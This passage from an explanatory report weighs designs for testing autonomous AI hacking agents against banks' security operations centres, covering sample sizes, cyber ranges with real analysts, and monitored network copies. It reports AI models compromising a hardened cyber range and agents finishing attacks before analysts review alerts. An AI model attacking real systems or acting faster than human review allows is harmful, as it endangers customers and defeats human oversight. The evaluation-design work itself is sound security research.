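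Smaller differences are not feasible to detect. Distinguishing 50% from 60% would require 388 independent scenarios in each group or, with the same correlation, 207 banks in each group.

Evaluators can learn more from each attack by recording how long the defenders took to detect it and which steps they noticed. If defenders typically caught human testers after nine days but caught the agent only after it had finished, the difference might be clear from tests at fewer banks. But the timings are comparable only if safeguards slow both attackers equally, and requiring a human to approve the agent's steps would slow the agent more.

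### Alternative designs

#### Both attackers in the same bank

If every bank faced one AI attack and one human attack, differences between banks would matter less. With the same detection rates and a correlation of 0.3 between the two outcomes, 31 banks would be enough, compared with 78 if each bank faced only one attack.

The human team and the AI agent should start with the same access and pursue equally difficult flags. A coin toss should decide which goes first, because defenders who catch the first intruder will probably watch more closely for the second. Evaluators also have to decide how to compare a human team that works for 12 weeks with an agent that finishes in an afternoon. They could give both the same budget or the same amount of time, and that choice might change which one wins.

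#### Random start dates

Each attack could also start at a random time. This would prevent the control team from choosing a week when the best analysts were on duty, and would make a rumour about the test less useful to the defenders. The escalation rate in randomly chosen weeks without an attack would show whether the SOC was unusually suspicious during the test.

The start time matters more for an AI agent than for a human team, because an agent's three-hour attack may meet only one shift, while a human team's 12-week attack meets them all. With a 40-hour office week, a start time chosen at random falls outside office hours 76% of the time. Attacks at those hours are realistic, but the people who must approve risky steps and restart broken systems would also have to be awake. The bank would also exclude periods such as Veldhaven's half-year accounts, so the results wouldn't apply to them.

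#### Pooled tests

A pooled test, in which several banks take part, is a poor way to increase the sample. If an agent attacks a supplier that serves ten banks, and the same SOC watches all the supplier's systems, the evaluators learn about only one group of defenders. An accident could also affect all ten banks. Pooling makes sense when the evaluators want to know whether an agent could get from one bank's data to another's.

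#### A realistic range with defenders

A simulated bank could employ real analysts who know that attacks will come but not when. Nobody's payments would be at risk, so an agent could work at full speed without approvals.

Ranges are also becoming more realistic. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had autonomously compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strengthened defences and no planted route for the attacker. It imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Adding analysts and ordinary office traffic to such a range would bring it closer to a covert test.

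Comparing 50% with 80% requires 78 independent attacks in total. If 1 alert in 1,000 came from an attack and a SOC received 17,000 alerts a week, the range could fit them into about five weeks, counting one alert per attack. One team's results would describe only that team, so the evaluators would need several teams. The analysts would also know that no real money was at stake and that their job was to defend against staged attacks, both of which could change how readily they escalate an alert.

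#### A copy watched by the real defenders

A compromise is to build a copy of part of the bank's network, fill it with dummy data and connect it to the bank's real SOC. The agent could attack only the copy, but alerts from the copy would arrive in the analysts' normal queue, and the analysts wouldn't know that these machines served no customers. No authority appears to have tried this proposed design.

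Having the agent attack a copy of the payment server would keep the most valuable part of a covert test, unwarned defenders with their usual workload, while removing most of the danger the agent poses. The defenders' response could still cause harm, for example if they shut down the real payment server as a precaution, so the bank would need a control team. The copy would also have to look ordinary, because an analyst who looked it up and found no owner or history might become suspicious for that reason rather than because of the attack.

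A cheaper version would record an agent's attack on a cyber range and feed the traces into the real SOC, much as SAIBERSOC injected synthetic attacks. This would test whether analysts notice the attack, but not how the agent would react to their response.

### Whether to use live banks at all

Opponents of using live banks could argue that customers in an ordinary covert test bear a small risk to make their own bank safer, whereas an AI evaluation would add to that risk to learn about someone else's product. They could add that the evidence would be weak, since one bank provides only a few observations.

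The answer would also go out of date quickly. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete doubles about every 4.7 months, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Almost eight months passed between the approval of Veldhaven's test plan and its attestation. At that rate of doubling, the best models could by then complete tasks about three times as long as when the bank chose its agent. A successful evaluation would also leave a detailed record of how to break into a bank.

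Supporters can reply that banks already face AI attackers without a control team, an agreed scope or any way to stop them. Fabian warns that agents often reach their goals before an analyst has time to review the alert. If that happened at Veldhaven, the bank would learn from a single attack, without a precise detection rate, that it needed software to block suspicious accounts automatically. A range could not show whether Veldhaven's analysts would have opened the alert in time on a night with an ordinary queue.

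This is a good reason to let an agent look for a particular bank's weaknesses, once the agent has a long safety record on copies and people approve its riskiest steps. It is a much weaker reason to use live banks to measure AI models' capabilities. Ranges with defenders, and copies watched by a bank's real SOC, could provide more observations with far less risk to customers.
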